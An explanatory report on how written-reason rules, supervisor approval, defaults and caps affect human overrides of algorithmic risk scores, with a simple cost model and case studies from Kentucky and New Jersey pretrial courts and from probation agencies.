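# How written reasons, supervisor approval and default settings affect overrides of algorithmic recommendations

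## What makes it costly to depart from a recommendation

Courts, welfare offices, banks and hospitals use software that recommends decisions about people, such as whether to detain someone, investigate a case or approve a loan. In most of these places, a staff member makes the final decision. An *override* is a decision by an authorised person that differs from the recommendation of an algorithm, score or rule. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that staff override. To interpret it, one needs to know which recommendations were counted, for example all of them or only those that flagged a high risk.

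Procedures seldom make it equally easy to accept and override a recommendation. *Override friction* is the extra time, effort or personal risk that a procedure imposes on staff who override a recommendation instead of accepting it. Some organisations add it deliberately to discourage careless or biased overrides. In others, it is a by-product of record-keeping. Either way, it affects which recommendations staff accept, and can make their decisions better or worse.

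### What the procedure may require

A caseworker in a public employment office might talk to a claimant for twenty minutes and then see a score that puts him in the group that gets the least help. She may think the score is wrong because he mentioned a sick parent at home and the software has no field for that. If she agrees with the score, she clicks once and calls the next person. If she disagrees, the next steps depend on the office.

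Under a *justification requirement*, the decision-maker must type a reason or pick one from a list, either before or after the override. Job centres use such requirements. Under *supervisor approval*, her override takes effect only when a second person or a committee agrees, so she must wait and tell someone senior that she thinks the system got it wrong. The office may also set a *default*, an outcome that is already selected or that takes effect if she does nothing. A *hard stop* is a software block that prevents an action until she meets a set condition. Hospitals use hard stops, for instance, to hold back a drug order until the doctor has called a pharmacist.

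Other measures apply to a staff member's record over months. An *override cap* limits the share of cases in which staff may override the algorithm. Even when the cap is only advisory, each override leaves less room for later cases that may need one more. An *adherence target* is a performance goal that measures staff by how closely their decisions match the algorithm, as some staff handling nursing-home coverage in the United States have experienced. In an *audit*, someone who did not make the decisions checks them afterwards. If auditors check only overrides, staff can avoid having to explain their decisions by agreeing with the algorithm.

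Most of these arrangements involve *asymmetric friction*, meaning they burden only one choice or direction, for example by requiring reasons to reject a recommendation but not to accept it. A caseworker can also get around them by changing an answer or two on the form and rerunning the score until the claimant lands in the group she wanted. Such *input adjustment* isn't recorded as an override, so a very low override rate may hide a good deal of disagreement.

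### A simple model

Suppose the caseworker thinks the recommendation has probability p of being wrong, and that she gains 10 points from correcting an error and loses 10 from introducing one. An override is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points to her. If the effort and worry of overriding subtract c points, she overrides when 20p − 10 > c. The probability p must therefore exceed 0.5 when c = 0 and 0.8 when c = 6.

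Suppose she reviews 100 cases, and p is 0.6 in 20 of them, 0.7 in 10, 0.9 in 5, and below 0.5 in the other 65. If her estimates are accurate and c is zero, she overrides 35 times and expects to be right in 23.5 of those cases (12 + 7 + 4.5) and wrong in 11.5. If c is 6, she overrides only in the five cases where p is 0.9 and expects to be right in 4.5 of them.

If the only change is that she is overconfident, so that the true chance of an error is always 0.2 lower than she believes, the results are different. She still behaves exactly as before, because she acts on her beliefs.

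| Reviewer | Cost c | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Net value in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 35 | 23.5 | 11.5 | +120 |
| Accurate | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | +40 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 35 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −20 |
| Overconfident | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | +20 |

(Net value counts 10 points for each right override and takes off 10 for each wrong one. It leaves out the caseworker's own cost.)

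So the same friction removes two thirds of the value of the accurate reviewer's overrides and turns the overconfident reviewer's overrides from harmful to useful. Yet the visible changes are similar. Both reviewers' override rates drop from 35% to 5% of all recommendations, and their remaining overrides are more often right, with accuracy rising from 67% to 90% for the accurate reviewer and from 47% to 70% for the overconfident one. A manager who saw only these figures would conclude that the friction had helped in both cases. The difference lies in the 30 overrides that each reviewer no longer makes, which an override log does not record. By dropping them, the accurate reviewer gave up 19 corrections to avoid 11 mistakes, while the overconfident one gave up 13 corrections to avoid 17 mistakes.

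In the model, if a reviewer overstates the chance of error by b, friction of c = 20b exactly offsets the bias. A reviewer with b = 0.2 therefore needs c = 4, and an accurate reviewer needs no friction. In practice, nobody knows b, which differs between colleagues and may differ between kinds of case for the same person.

A retail field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, described in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), illustrates that last complication. Merchants at a seller of replacement car parts overrode 71.24% of a data-driven tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Yet overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for products in decline. The likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for the newer products, so the merchants had information about them that was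 missing from its data. Requiring merchants to fill in the same form for every override would have discouraged both the profitable and the unprofitable ones.

So far we have assumed that the caseworker knows p without effort, but she has to read the file to learn it. Friction can do the most harm by discouraging her from reading. With c = 0, the option to override is worth 120 points to her over 100 cases, or 1.2 points a case. With c = 6, she gains only 2 points on each of five overrides, or 0.1 points a case. Suppose that reading a file properly takes effort equal to half a point. She will read when c = 0 but not when c = 6, because she would hardly ever act on what she found. She then overrides nothing, not even the five strong cases. This is *rubber-stamping*, which means accepting recommendations without examining the case, and she does it although she is rational and fairly conscientious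 and nobody told her to.

The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that having to write down a reason makes the reviewer look again and notice that the reason is weak. The form would then improve her estimate of p as well as raising the threshold for an override, and even an accurate reviewer could benefit from it.

### Paperwork as a screen

Economists use the term "money-burning" for costs that hurt one party and directly benefit nobody. Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, treat bureaucratic procedures at work as a leading example. In their model, a principal, such as an employer, delegates a choice to a better-informed agent and can attach a wasteful cost to particular choices. They prove that the best contract can include such costs, even when the principal can also pay or charge the agent for particular choices, subject to a limit on the payments.

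The intuition holds for the caseworker if her estimates are accurate but she likes helping the person in front of her and gets 4 points of satisfaction from any override. She would then override whenever p exceeded 0.3. A form whose burden offsets those 4 points would raise the threshold back to 0.5. The agency does not have to know p in any single case, because she decides which requests are worth the effort.

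But the effort spent on the forms is lost. In the example, 35 forms at 4 points each use up 140 points, while the overrides they let through are worth 120. An agency that bore all of that loss would do better to forbid overrides. The form makes sense only if it is tiresome for the caseworker but takes few of the agency's resources, or if errors matter much more than staff time. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for such waste to be part of the best contract. It also gives conditions under which a simple cap is best when waste is ruled out. The cap limits the action the agent may choose, so it is more like a rule that an override may move a case by at most one risk level than a quota on overrides.

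Another weakness of the screening idea is that it assumes caseworkers are more willing to do the paperwork when the case for an override is stronger. Willingness also depends on workload, since a caseworker with fifteen people waiting has less time for the form than one with an empty waiting room. If the busier caseworker overrides less for this reason, a claimant's chance of an override depends partly on the length of the queue.

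### Advice as a reference point

People can have a reason to follow a recommendation even when departing from it requires no paperwork. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start from the observation that a recommendation changes how a mistake feels. If a judge releases someone who then reoffends, the error is the same whether or not detention was recommended, but if it was, there is a record that the judge was advised against release. In their model, the decision-maker therefore bears an extra loss, Δ, when she departs from the recommendation and the departure turns out badly.

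An override is now worth 10p − (10 + Δ)(1 − p) to the caseworker, so she overrides only when p is above (10 + Δ)/(20 + Δ). With Δ = 10 this threshold is two thirds, and she no longer overrides in the twenty cases where p is 0.6. With Δ = 30 it is 0.8, the same as when the form took 6 points off the value of an override.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two sources for Δ. The first is institutional. Bad outcomes trigger audits, complaints and lawsuits, which go worse for someone who ignored the recommendation. The second is psychological. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people measure outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If the recommended action sets the reference point and losses weigh λ times as much as gains, then Δ equals (λ − 1) times the ordinary loss from the error. A λ of 2 yields the Δ of 10 above. On this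 account, a recommendation creates some friction as soon as it appears, even if nobody has designed a procedure for overriding it.

Institutional penalties for departing from a recommendation usually fall more heavily on one kind of error. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may be sued. When a judge detains someone who would have behaved well if released, nobody sees the good behaviour. Similarly, a hiring manager who rejects a good applicant doesn't see the good work she does elsewhere. The risk of blame therefore pushes people towards the cautious option, most strongly when the recommendation is also cautious.

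McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger Δ makes people follow recommendations more, which worsens outcomes because decisions no longer reflect what the decision-maker privately knows. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse outcomes than giving none. They suggest recommending the over-followed option less often, or having the algorithm withhold its advice when it is unsure. But these results assume an accurate reviewer, who interprets the recommendation correctly and agrees with the designer about how bad each kind of error is. If the two disagree about that, McLaughlin and Spiess note, the added pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions, which brings the argument back to screening.

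They also consider a flat cost on every departure, whether or not it turns out badly, which is c in the caseworker's model. Unlike blame, which applies only to mistakes, this cost can deter her even when she is sure the recommendation is wrong. If c is 12, she lets the recommendation stand even when p = 1, because correcting a certain error is worth only 10 to her. A long approval queue may therefore stop her when she is sure, but an audit that opens only after a bad outcome should not, provided she trusts the auditors to look at whether she was right.

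Guidance on human oversight mostly treats personal risk to operators as something to remove. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of advice from the EU's data protection supervisor, says operators should be able to act without fear of repercussions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that overriding should not hurt the careers of people measured on throughput. Neither recommendation rules out a short form for overrides, but both are hard to reconcile with adherence targets and with audits that examine only overrides.

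### How to recognise a rubber stamp

Under the UK provisions headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended in 2025, a decision with "no meaningful human involvement" counts as based solely on automated processing, and further safeguards can then apply. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, requires a reviewer with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. The impact assessment published with the draft refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

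An override rate is hard to interpret without the tool's error rate. A reviewer who overrides 3% of recommendations may be doing an excellent job if the tool is wrong 3% of the time, and a terrible one if it is wrong 30% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on oversight of software that writes and tests other software, therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. Even matching rates prove little, because the reviewer may have overridden the wrong cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate doesn't prove good review either, and recommends that someone read actual cases alongside the metrics.

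Time per case is the easiest further evidence to collect. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, which they used mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the person. Twenty seconds is too short to examine such a case properly, though it might be enough to check whether an address matches. Time per case should therefore be compared with the time a competent person needs for the task. It should exclude minutes spent typing justifications, which lengthen an override without showing that anyone read the file.

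A stronger test plants errors. The office slips into the queue some files whose recommendations it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers catch. A software fault that comes to light later offers the same test for free, since one can go back and ask whether overrides rose while the scores were wrong. Friction complicates the reading, though. A caseworker who waves a planted error through may not have looked, or she may have spotted it and decided that it was not worth a meeting with her supervisor. The remedy is different in each case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's, and this helps to tell the two apart. If early judgements often differ from the recommendation and final decisions almost never do, the reviewers are examining cases and then giving way. (Some of that will be honest persuasion, so the gap is an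 upper limit on what friction suppresses.)

Overrides should also track the facts of the case, clustering where the file contains something the algorithm lacks, like the sick parent, and where the algorithm's own evidence is weak. If they depend mainly on which supervisor is on duty, that suggests people are responding to the procedure. Tracking facts is not enough, since a prejudiced reviewer's overrides track facts too. Agreements need the same scrutiny, but most procedures collect reasons only for overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests documenting reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements.

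None of this has become an agreed standard. Under the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems are expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining effective oversight and developing tests for it as unsolved problems.

### Green's objection

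All of this assumes that a reviewer who is free to override and examines the case can improve on the recommendation. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments have taken this for granted. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Few cite evidence that people can do what the policy expects.

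The evidence Green assembles indicates that people mostly cannot catch an algorithm's mistakes. They follow wrong recommendations and discount accurate ones. Training and explicit instructions to verify do not eliminate automation bias, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning can increase trust in it even when it is wrong. Police in London who checked the output of a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The underlying problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

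Green concludes from this that oversight rules help flawed tools into use by making them look safe. When harm follows, he argues, the blame falls on the person using the tool, although managers and vendors chose it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief all blamed poor investigative work. Official bodies have since moved some way towards Green's view. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, wrote that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability.

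Green's evidence gives reasons both for and against making overrides harder. Friction should help if staff override badly, like the overconfident reviewer, but if they already defer too readily, it makes them defer even more. Both problems can occur in the same office, and even in the same person's work on different files.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A combination can fall short of that standard and still beat the unaided human. McLaughlin and Spiess found an exception to the average in their own online experiment, where people made 25 simulated hiring decisions with help from differently designed algorithms. The best design assumed that people would take advice selectively,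 when they were unsure. People using it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone.

Green says the extent to which better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question. He thinks researchers should evaluate mechanisms already in use, including written justification and supervisor approval for overrides. He doubts that any of these mechanisms can fully fix the problem, and he would put the burden of proof on the agency, which should show that its proposed form of oversight works and win public approval for the tool before using it.

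## Written findings and release by default in Kentucky and New Jersey courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release him on his own recognizance, a promise to return to court, or on an unsecured bond, which costs him money only if he breaks its terms. With money bail he must pay before he leaves, so poor defendants stay in jail over sums that others pay the same day. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) report in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* that 12% of the people in New Jersey's jails in 2012 were there only because they could not pay $2,500 or less.

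A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new charge if released, based mainly on his criminal record. New Jersey's version, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new offences, plus a warning flag for violence. In the New Jersey Judiciary's newest report to the legislature, 10.9% of defendants released in 2023 with the lowest new-offence score faced a new charge while awaiting trial, compared with 66.2% of those with the highest.

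Turning a risk score into a recommendation requires someone to decide how much risk is too much. Kentucky's legislature made that decision by statute, while New Jersey's courts use a table that combines the scores with the current charge. Both states left the final decision to the judge. Some probation departments cap overrides or require a supervisor's approval, but neither state did so.

### Kentucky's House Bill 463

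House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options*, a court must consider whether the defendant might flee, miss trial or endanger the public. If the risk is low on all three, the court "shall" release the defendant on recognizance or an unsecured bond, though it may add other conditions. Under a later version of the statutes, moderate-risk defendants get the same release, but the court must consider added conditions such as GPS monitoring. The presumption of release does not cover high-risk defendants.

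The court "shall" release a defendant who poses a low risk, but the court also determines whether he does, and the score is one of the things it must consider. A judge who thinks a low-scoring defendant is dangerous can find that his risk is high, and then has no duty to release him. The judge can therefore override the score-based recommendation while complying with the statute.

Neither the low-risk nor the moderate-risk provision requires written reasons. House Bill 463 put that requirement in a separate section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), which covers drug offences for which a conviction may lead to presumptive probation. Courts must release these defendants without money bail unless they find a flight risk or a danger to the defendant or others. A court that makes such a finding must "document the reasons for denying the release in a written order". For most charges, therefore,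 courts only had to make a finding to depart from the default.

Kentucky already had a presumption of release before House Bill 463. An older provision, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond* (2011), required courts to release defendants without payment unless they determined that this would not reasonably assure the defendant's appearance. Judges had been setting money bail despite this provision. House Bill 463 added a presumption tied to each defendant's risk.

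### What happened to bail decisions

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) uses data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to compare bail decisions and their outcomes before the law and for several years after it. This comparison can show an abrupt change, but it cannot separate the effects of provisions that began on the same day. The Intercept (2020) reports her finding that release without having to post bail rose abruptly, by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect and by more among low- and moderate-risk defendants. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016 as judges, in Stevenson's words, "were going back to their prior ways."

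The effect on who actually left jail was smaller. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the pretrial release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, it would have risen by 37 points, so the reform achieved about a ninth of what it could have. (The 13 points and the 4 points cover different groups, but part of the gap is easy to explain. Some of the people whom judges now released for free would otherwise have paid their bail.)

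The brief also reports that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the default in nearly two thirds of those cases. This override rate covers only lenient recommendations, and rates varied widely among judges. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* later reported that nearly 60% of the state's cases were subject to money bail, and argued that where Kentuckians live determines whether they stay in jail.

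A high override rate doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so the judges' caution had some basis. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Why the default held so weakly

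Perhaps making a finding took too little effort to deter judges from overriding the default. Even in the drug cases, where the court had to write down its reasons, the statute sets no standard of detail, so a judge could plausibly write only "flight risk", which is also the legal exception. This would explain why overrides were common, but not why they increased. Judges followed the default much more in the first months than they did later, although a finding took about as much effort in 2016 as in 2011, unless practice had made judges quicker at it.

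A lack of checking fits the timing better. Within a week of the law taking effect, the public defender Preston (2011) wrote that "aggressive bail appeals" would be necessary. He expected courts to violate the new law or bend it to fit their detention practices unless they changed those practices or already strongly favoured release. But an appeal takes a lawyer's time, and a defendant facing a few hundred dollars of bail may well pay it or plead guilty before a higher court reviews his case. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports that criminal justice mostly lacks rules for using risk assessment, including standards for judicial review. If few appeals came, judges would have gradually learned that overrides had no consequences, which would produce the slow return to old habits that Stevenson found. This is an inference, and a yearly count of bail appeals and their outcomes would test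 it.

Neither of these explains why judges wanted to override. They probably feared blame, which falls on bad releases and hardly ever on needless detention. Kentucky's judges have particular reason to fear it because they are elected. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers evidence from competitive partisan elections elsewhere. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards, with little change in pretrial misconduct. The result doesn't apply directly to Kentucky, where judicial elections are nonpartisan and the recommendations favoured release, but it does show judges becoming more cautious before an election without much benefit to the public.

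The kind of default matters here too. House Bill 463 still required a judge to order each release, so it did not create a default in the strict sense. Kentucky later created one through its Administrative Release programme. Between 2013 and 2017, the programme automatically released people with low risk scores who were facing certain misdemeanour charges, so no judge had to decide on the release, sign it or find a reason to avoid it (Albright, 2025).

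### Albright's test of recommendations as cover

If fear of blame drives overrides, a recommendation to release should by itself reduce them, because a judge who follows it can cite the recommendation if the release goes wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess's model also predicts this. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests the prediction on Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013.

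The effect of a recommendation is hard to isolate because it usually comes with a risk score, and a judge who becomes more lenient may just have learned from the score that the defendant is safer than he looks. Kentucky's reform happened to separate the two. According to the summary in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), judges saw risk scores both before and after June 2011, but from that month they also received recommendations for leniency in cases with scores below a sharp cut-off. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly the same risk, and judges saw scores for both groups but received recommendations only for the lower one.

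This allows researchers to compare decisions before and after the law, and on either side of the cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges made lenient decisions in 30% of cases just below the cut-off before the law and 45% after it, while the share just above rose from 28% to 32%. The 4-point rise above the cut-off reflects whatever changed for everyone, such as publicity about the reform. Subtracting it from the 15-point rise below the cut-off gives an estimated effect of 11 points for the recommendation. The method assumes that without the recommendation, both shares would have changed by the same number of points.

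Albright estimates that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. On a base of 30 lenient decisions per hundred, that would mean 9 to 12 more. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright put the effect at 50% and wrote of "reputational cover". The 2025 version attributes the effect to reduced liability for mistakes, and Albright's current abstract refers more cautiously to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

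The estimate is strong evidence that the recommendation had an effect beyond that of the score alone. The evidence that judges followed it for cover is weaker, since Albright observes their decisions but not their fears. A judge might also have followed the recommendation because a statute now contained the word "shall", or because she took the cut-off as a sign of how much risk the legislature was willing to accept. The requirement for a contrary finding also began on the same date and applied on the same side of the cut-off. The design can therefore separate the effect of the score from the combined effect of the recommendation, the legal presumption and the added difficulty of departing from it, but it can't separate those three from each other.

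The parts of the bundle may also depend on one another. Suppose a judge chooses the option she expects to burden her less, and a defendant has a 10% chance of a new charge. Blame for a bad release is a burden of 10 points, so releasing him carries an average burden of 1 point. Setting bail for someone who would have behaved well is a burden of 0.5 points, or 0.45 on average, so she sets bail. If she must write a finding to set bail, that adds 0.2 points and brings bail to 0.65, which is still less than 1. If instead a recommendation cuts the blame from 10 points to 6, release falls to 0.6, which is still more than 0.45. With both in place, release is 0.6 and bail is 0.65, so she releases him. An evaluator could not credit the release to either measure alone, because neither would have changed her decision without the other.

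How well a recommendation protects a judge from blame depends on what people think of the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how criminal court judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of these tools, starts from the problem that scores can misrepresent risk and so undermine the standing of the officials who use them. A few well-publicised crimes by low-scoring defendants might be enough to get judges blamed for following the score. That could also have helped cause Kentucky's reform to fade. Albright's data end in 2013 and come from the reform's early years.

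### New Jersey's explanation requirement

New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act took effect on 1 January 2017. It applies to defendants whom police charge on a complaint-warrant. These defendants are jailed and, unless the prosecutor seeks detention, receive a release decision within 48 hours. Staff of the court's Pretrial Services Program check the defendant's criminal history and calculate the scores. According to Anderson and colleagues, they then recommend release on recognizance, release under one of four levels of monitoring, or no release. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all receive the recommendation before the first hearing, and the judge reads it into the record.

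Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021), a court that departs from a risk assessment's recommendation when determining a method of release or setting release conditions must explain why in the document that authorises the release. A judge must therefore give reasons for ordering weekly reporting where staff recommended monthly phone calls, or the reverse, but not for following the recommendation. The rule makes overriding a recommendation more work than accepting it, but it treats lenient and severe departures alike, whereas Kentucky's drug provision required reasons only when the court refused release.

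Judges sometimes depart from the recommendation because the law requires it, not because they disagree. In its 2026 answers to the state legislature, the New Jersey Judiciary stresses that a court may hold someone only if the prosecutor files a motion for detention. If staff recommend no release and the prosecutor files nothing, the judge must release the defendant. An override rate that includes every departure from the recommendation would wrongly count that release as the judge's decision to override.

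New Jersey's Supreme Court has also made it harder for judges to detain defendants by simply following a recommendation against release. A court rule had allowed judges to treat such a recommendation as sufficient evidence, on its face, to overcome the presumption that a defendant goes free. Some charges, such as carjacking and first-degree robbery, lead to that recommendation whatever the score, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's summary of the 2018 case. A judge could therefore detain someone by citing a recommendation based only on the charge. In *State v. Mercedes* and *State v. Travis*, the court revised the rule so that judges need reasons beyond such a recommendation to detain a defendant, except for the few charges, such as murder, where the law presumes detention.

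### How often New Jersey judges agree

The judiciary's newest report, for 2022 to 2024, tests whether the scores predict misconduct but does not give the rate at which judges agreed with recommendations. The New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature* has tables of release decisions, but they do not compare the decisions with what staff had recommended. These tables can be compared with the Judiciary's preliminary figures for the first half of 2025. The percentages below leave out cases that ended before a release decision or were still pending.

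| Initial decision | 2018 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Monitoring level 1 | 17.8% | 22.8% |
| Monitoring level 2 | 17.9% | 14.0% |
| Monitoring level 3 | 28.6% | 29.4% |
| Level 3 with electronic monitoring or home detention | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Detention | 20.4% | 20.6% |

The pattern is steady for a period that includes a pandemic and several amendments, and it shows nothing like the return to old habits seen in Kentucky. Judges could have produced it either by following the framework closely or by overriding it often, in both directions and in roughly the same proportions each year.

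*From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (Rengifo, Flores and Jackson, 2021), a small observational study, comes closer to measuring an agreement rate. It used a random sample of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors departed from the guidelines in 16% of cases, or about 60 hearings, and judges adopted most of these requests to increase supervision. Between 8% and 16% of cases therefore ended in stricter supervision than recommended, at a prosecutor's request. The total override rate would be higher if judges also departed on their own initiative or at the defence's request. The share of departures at prosecutors' request is far below the override rate of nearly two thirds for Kentucky's median judge, but the two figures measure different things. An override in Kentucky meant money bail in place of release without payment, while in New Jersey it could be as slight as one more phone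 call a month.

Courts appear to follow the harshest recommendation much less often. Since 2022, Pretrial Services has had to recommend against release for certain gun offences. In the 2026 answers, the New Jersey Judiciary counted 146 charges under the listed gun statutes on complaint-warrants in the year to June 2025. Courts detained the defendants facing 74 of those charges (50.7%). If all 146 carried the mandatory recommendation, courts departed from it about half the time. However, these figures count charges, and one defendant can face several. The judiciary also could not tell how many detention motions prosecutors had filed, so some defendants were probably released because prosecutors did not seek detention.

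Judges granted 57.4% of the detention motions they decided in 2017 and 51.2% in 2018, according to the 2018 report, and 49.6% in 2019, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for that year. These rates measure how often judges agreed with prosecutors, who may seek detention when staff have recommended release, but they still suggest that judges don't approve requests automatically.

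### Who reads the reasons

Prosecutors have had a reason to check compliance with New Jersey's rule from the start. In 2017 a trial judge departed from a recommendation to detain a defendant without writing an explanation, and the prosecution appealed. The case, *State v. Baker* (2017), had reached the Supreme Court of New Jersey by 1 June, five months after the reform began, and the justices sent it back to the trial court for a written explanation. The remedy was mild, and an explanation that a judge is ordered to write months later may reflect what sounds defensible more than why the judge made the decision. But every judge in the state could see that leaving out the reasons might bring a case back.

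Prosecutors also challenged the substance of decisions. In *State v. C.W.*, another early appeal, they contested a trial court's refusal to detain a defendant. One question for Judge Sabatino was how much weight to give a juvenile record, which the risk scores leave out. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that appeal courts should ask whether a judge relied on improper or irrelevant factors, ignored relevant ones or made a clear error of judgement. Appeal courts need the judge's written reasons to check this.

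In Kentucky, the person checking an override would usually have been the defendant's lawyer, because an override there meant money bail or detention. Preston's call for appeals amounts to asking defence lawyers to do that checking. They had less to work with than defence lawyers in New Jersey because the general risk provisions required no written reasons, and their clients lost the incentive to appeal once they paid bail. New Jersey arranged for public defenders to represent every eligible defendant provisionally at the first hearing, so both sides have someone present who knows what staff recommended. Neither arrangement guarantees equal scrutiny of lenient and harsh overrides. Both of the early New Jersey appeals came from prosecutors objecting to leniency. If prosecutors appeal more readily than defence lawyers do, a rule that applies equally to both will make judges more careful about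 lenient overrides than about harsh ones.

Neither state's experience isolates the effect of a written-reason rule, so we can't conclude that New Jersey's reform lasted because somebody read the reasons. Kentucky introduced its written-findings requirement together with the recommendation, the presumption of release and a credit towards bail for days spent in jail. New Jersey changed even more at once. Anderson and colleagues list the near-elimination of money bail, the scores and framework, detention without bail, a monitoring programme and speedy-trial limits. They found only three cases in 2017 in which a judge set bail as an initial condition of release, so New Jersey's judges had largely lost the option of setting bail, which Kentucky's judges went back to using. Police also began sending fewer people to jail in the first place, as the share of defendants charged by summons rose from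 54% in 2014 to 71% in 2017.

The effects of New Jersey's act also have no clear start date, because courts and lawyers were already reviewing local jail populations in 2016 to prepare for it. The state's pretrial jail population fell from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 at the end of 2018, but 47% of that drop came in 2016, before the act took effect. To measure what the explanation requirement adds, a state would have to keep the score, the recommendation and the available options the same and introduce the requirement in some courts earlier than in others.

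## Supervisor sign-off and caps on overrides in probation and detention

Judges in Kentucky and New Jersey could override a recommendation on their own, but probation officers often cannot. Many agencies require a supervisor to approve each override, or set a limit on how many overrides staff should make. Child-abuse hotlines also use supervisor approval, and banks monitor override rates.

Probation is a good place to check whether overrides are right, because people on probation live in the community. If an officer treats someone with a low risk score as dangerous, researchers can still count that person's later arrests, which they could not do if the person were in detention.

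### From a score to a supervision level

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to rate a person on 15 items about criminal history, work and education, drugs and alcohol, social networks and attitude to supervision. Scores run from 0 to 18, with 0–5 classed as low risk, 6–9 as low/moderate, 10–12 as moderate, and 13 or more as high. The level guides how closely the officer supervises the person. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) reports that officers in its data averaged 1.1 contacts a month for low-risk people and 3.3 for high-risk people, counting calls to employers and relatives.

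A *professional override* changes a person's risk level but not their score. For example, an officer who thinks a man with 4 points is more dangerous than his score indicates may supervise him as moderate risk. Under federal policy, these overrides should be rare, and there are two types. Policy overrides are for people with sex offence convictions, persistent violence, severe mental illness, or a long record at a young age. Discretionary overrides are for any other reason, and the officer must write a comprehensive justification. A supervisor must approve both types.

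The *Oregon Administrative Rules* require officers to give a reason for every override but let each county decide whether a supervisor must also approve it. In Orange County, California, supervisors approve overrides of juvenile classifications, according to the Orange County Probation Department's *Juvenile Risk/Needs Assessment and Reassessment Packet* (2022). But the officer assigned to the case also enters the answers that produce the score, so a supervisor who looks closely only at override requests would miss any answers the officer adjusted to change the score.

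### Where the 10% figure comes from

The best-known override cap is in the manual for the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a risk tool that many probation and prison services in the United States and Canada use. The manual advises overriding fewer than 10% of cases, according to *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, a guide from the tool's publisher, MHS. MHS explains that statistical scores usually predict reoffending better than staff do, but that staff did better in a few studies, so banning overrides would go too far. This reasoning supports keeping overrides rare, but it doesn't show why the limit should be 10% rather than 5% or 15%.

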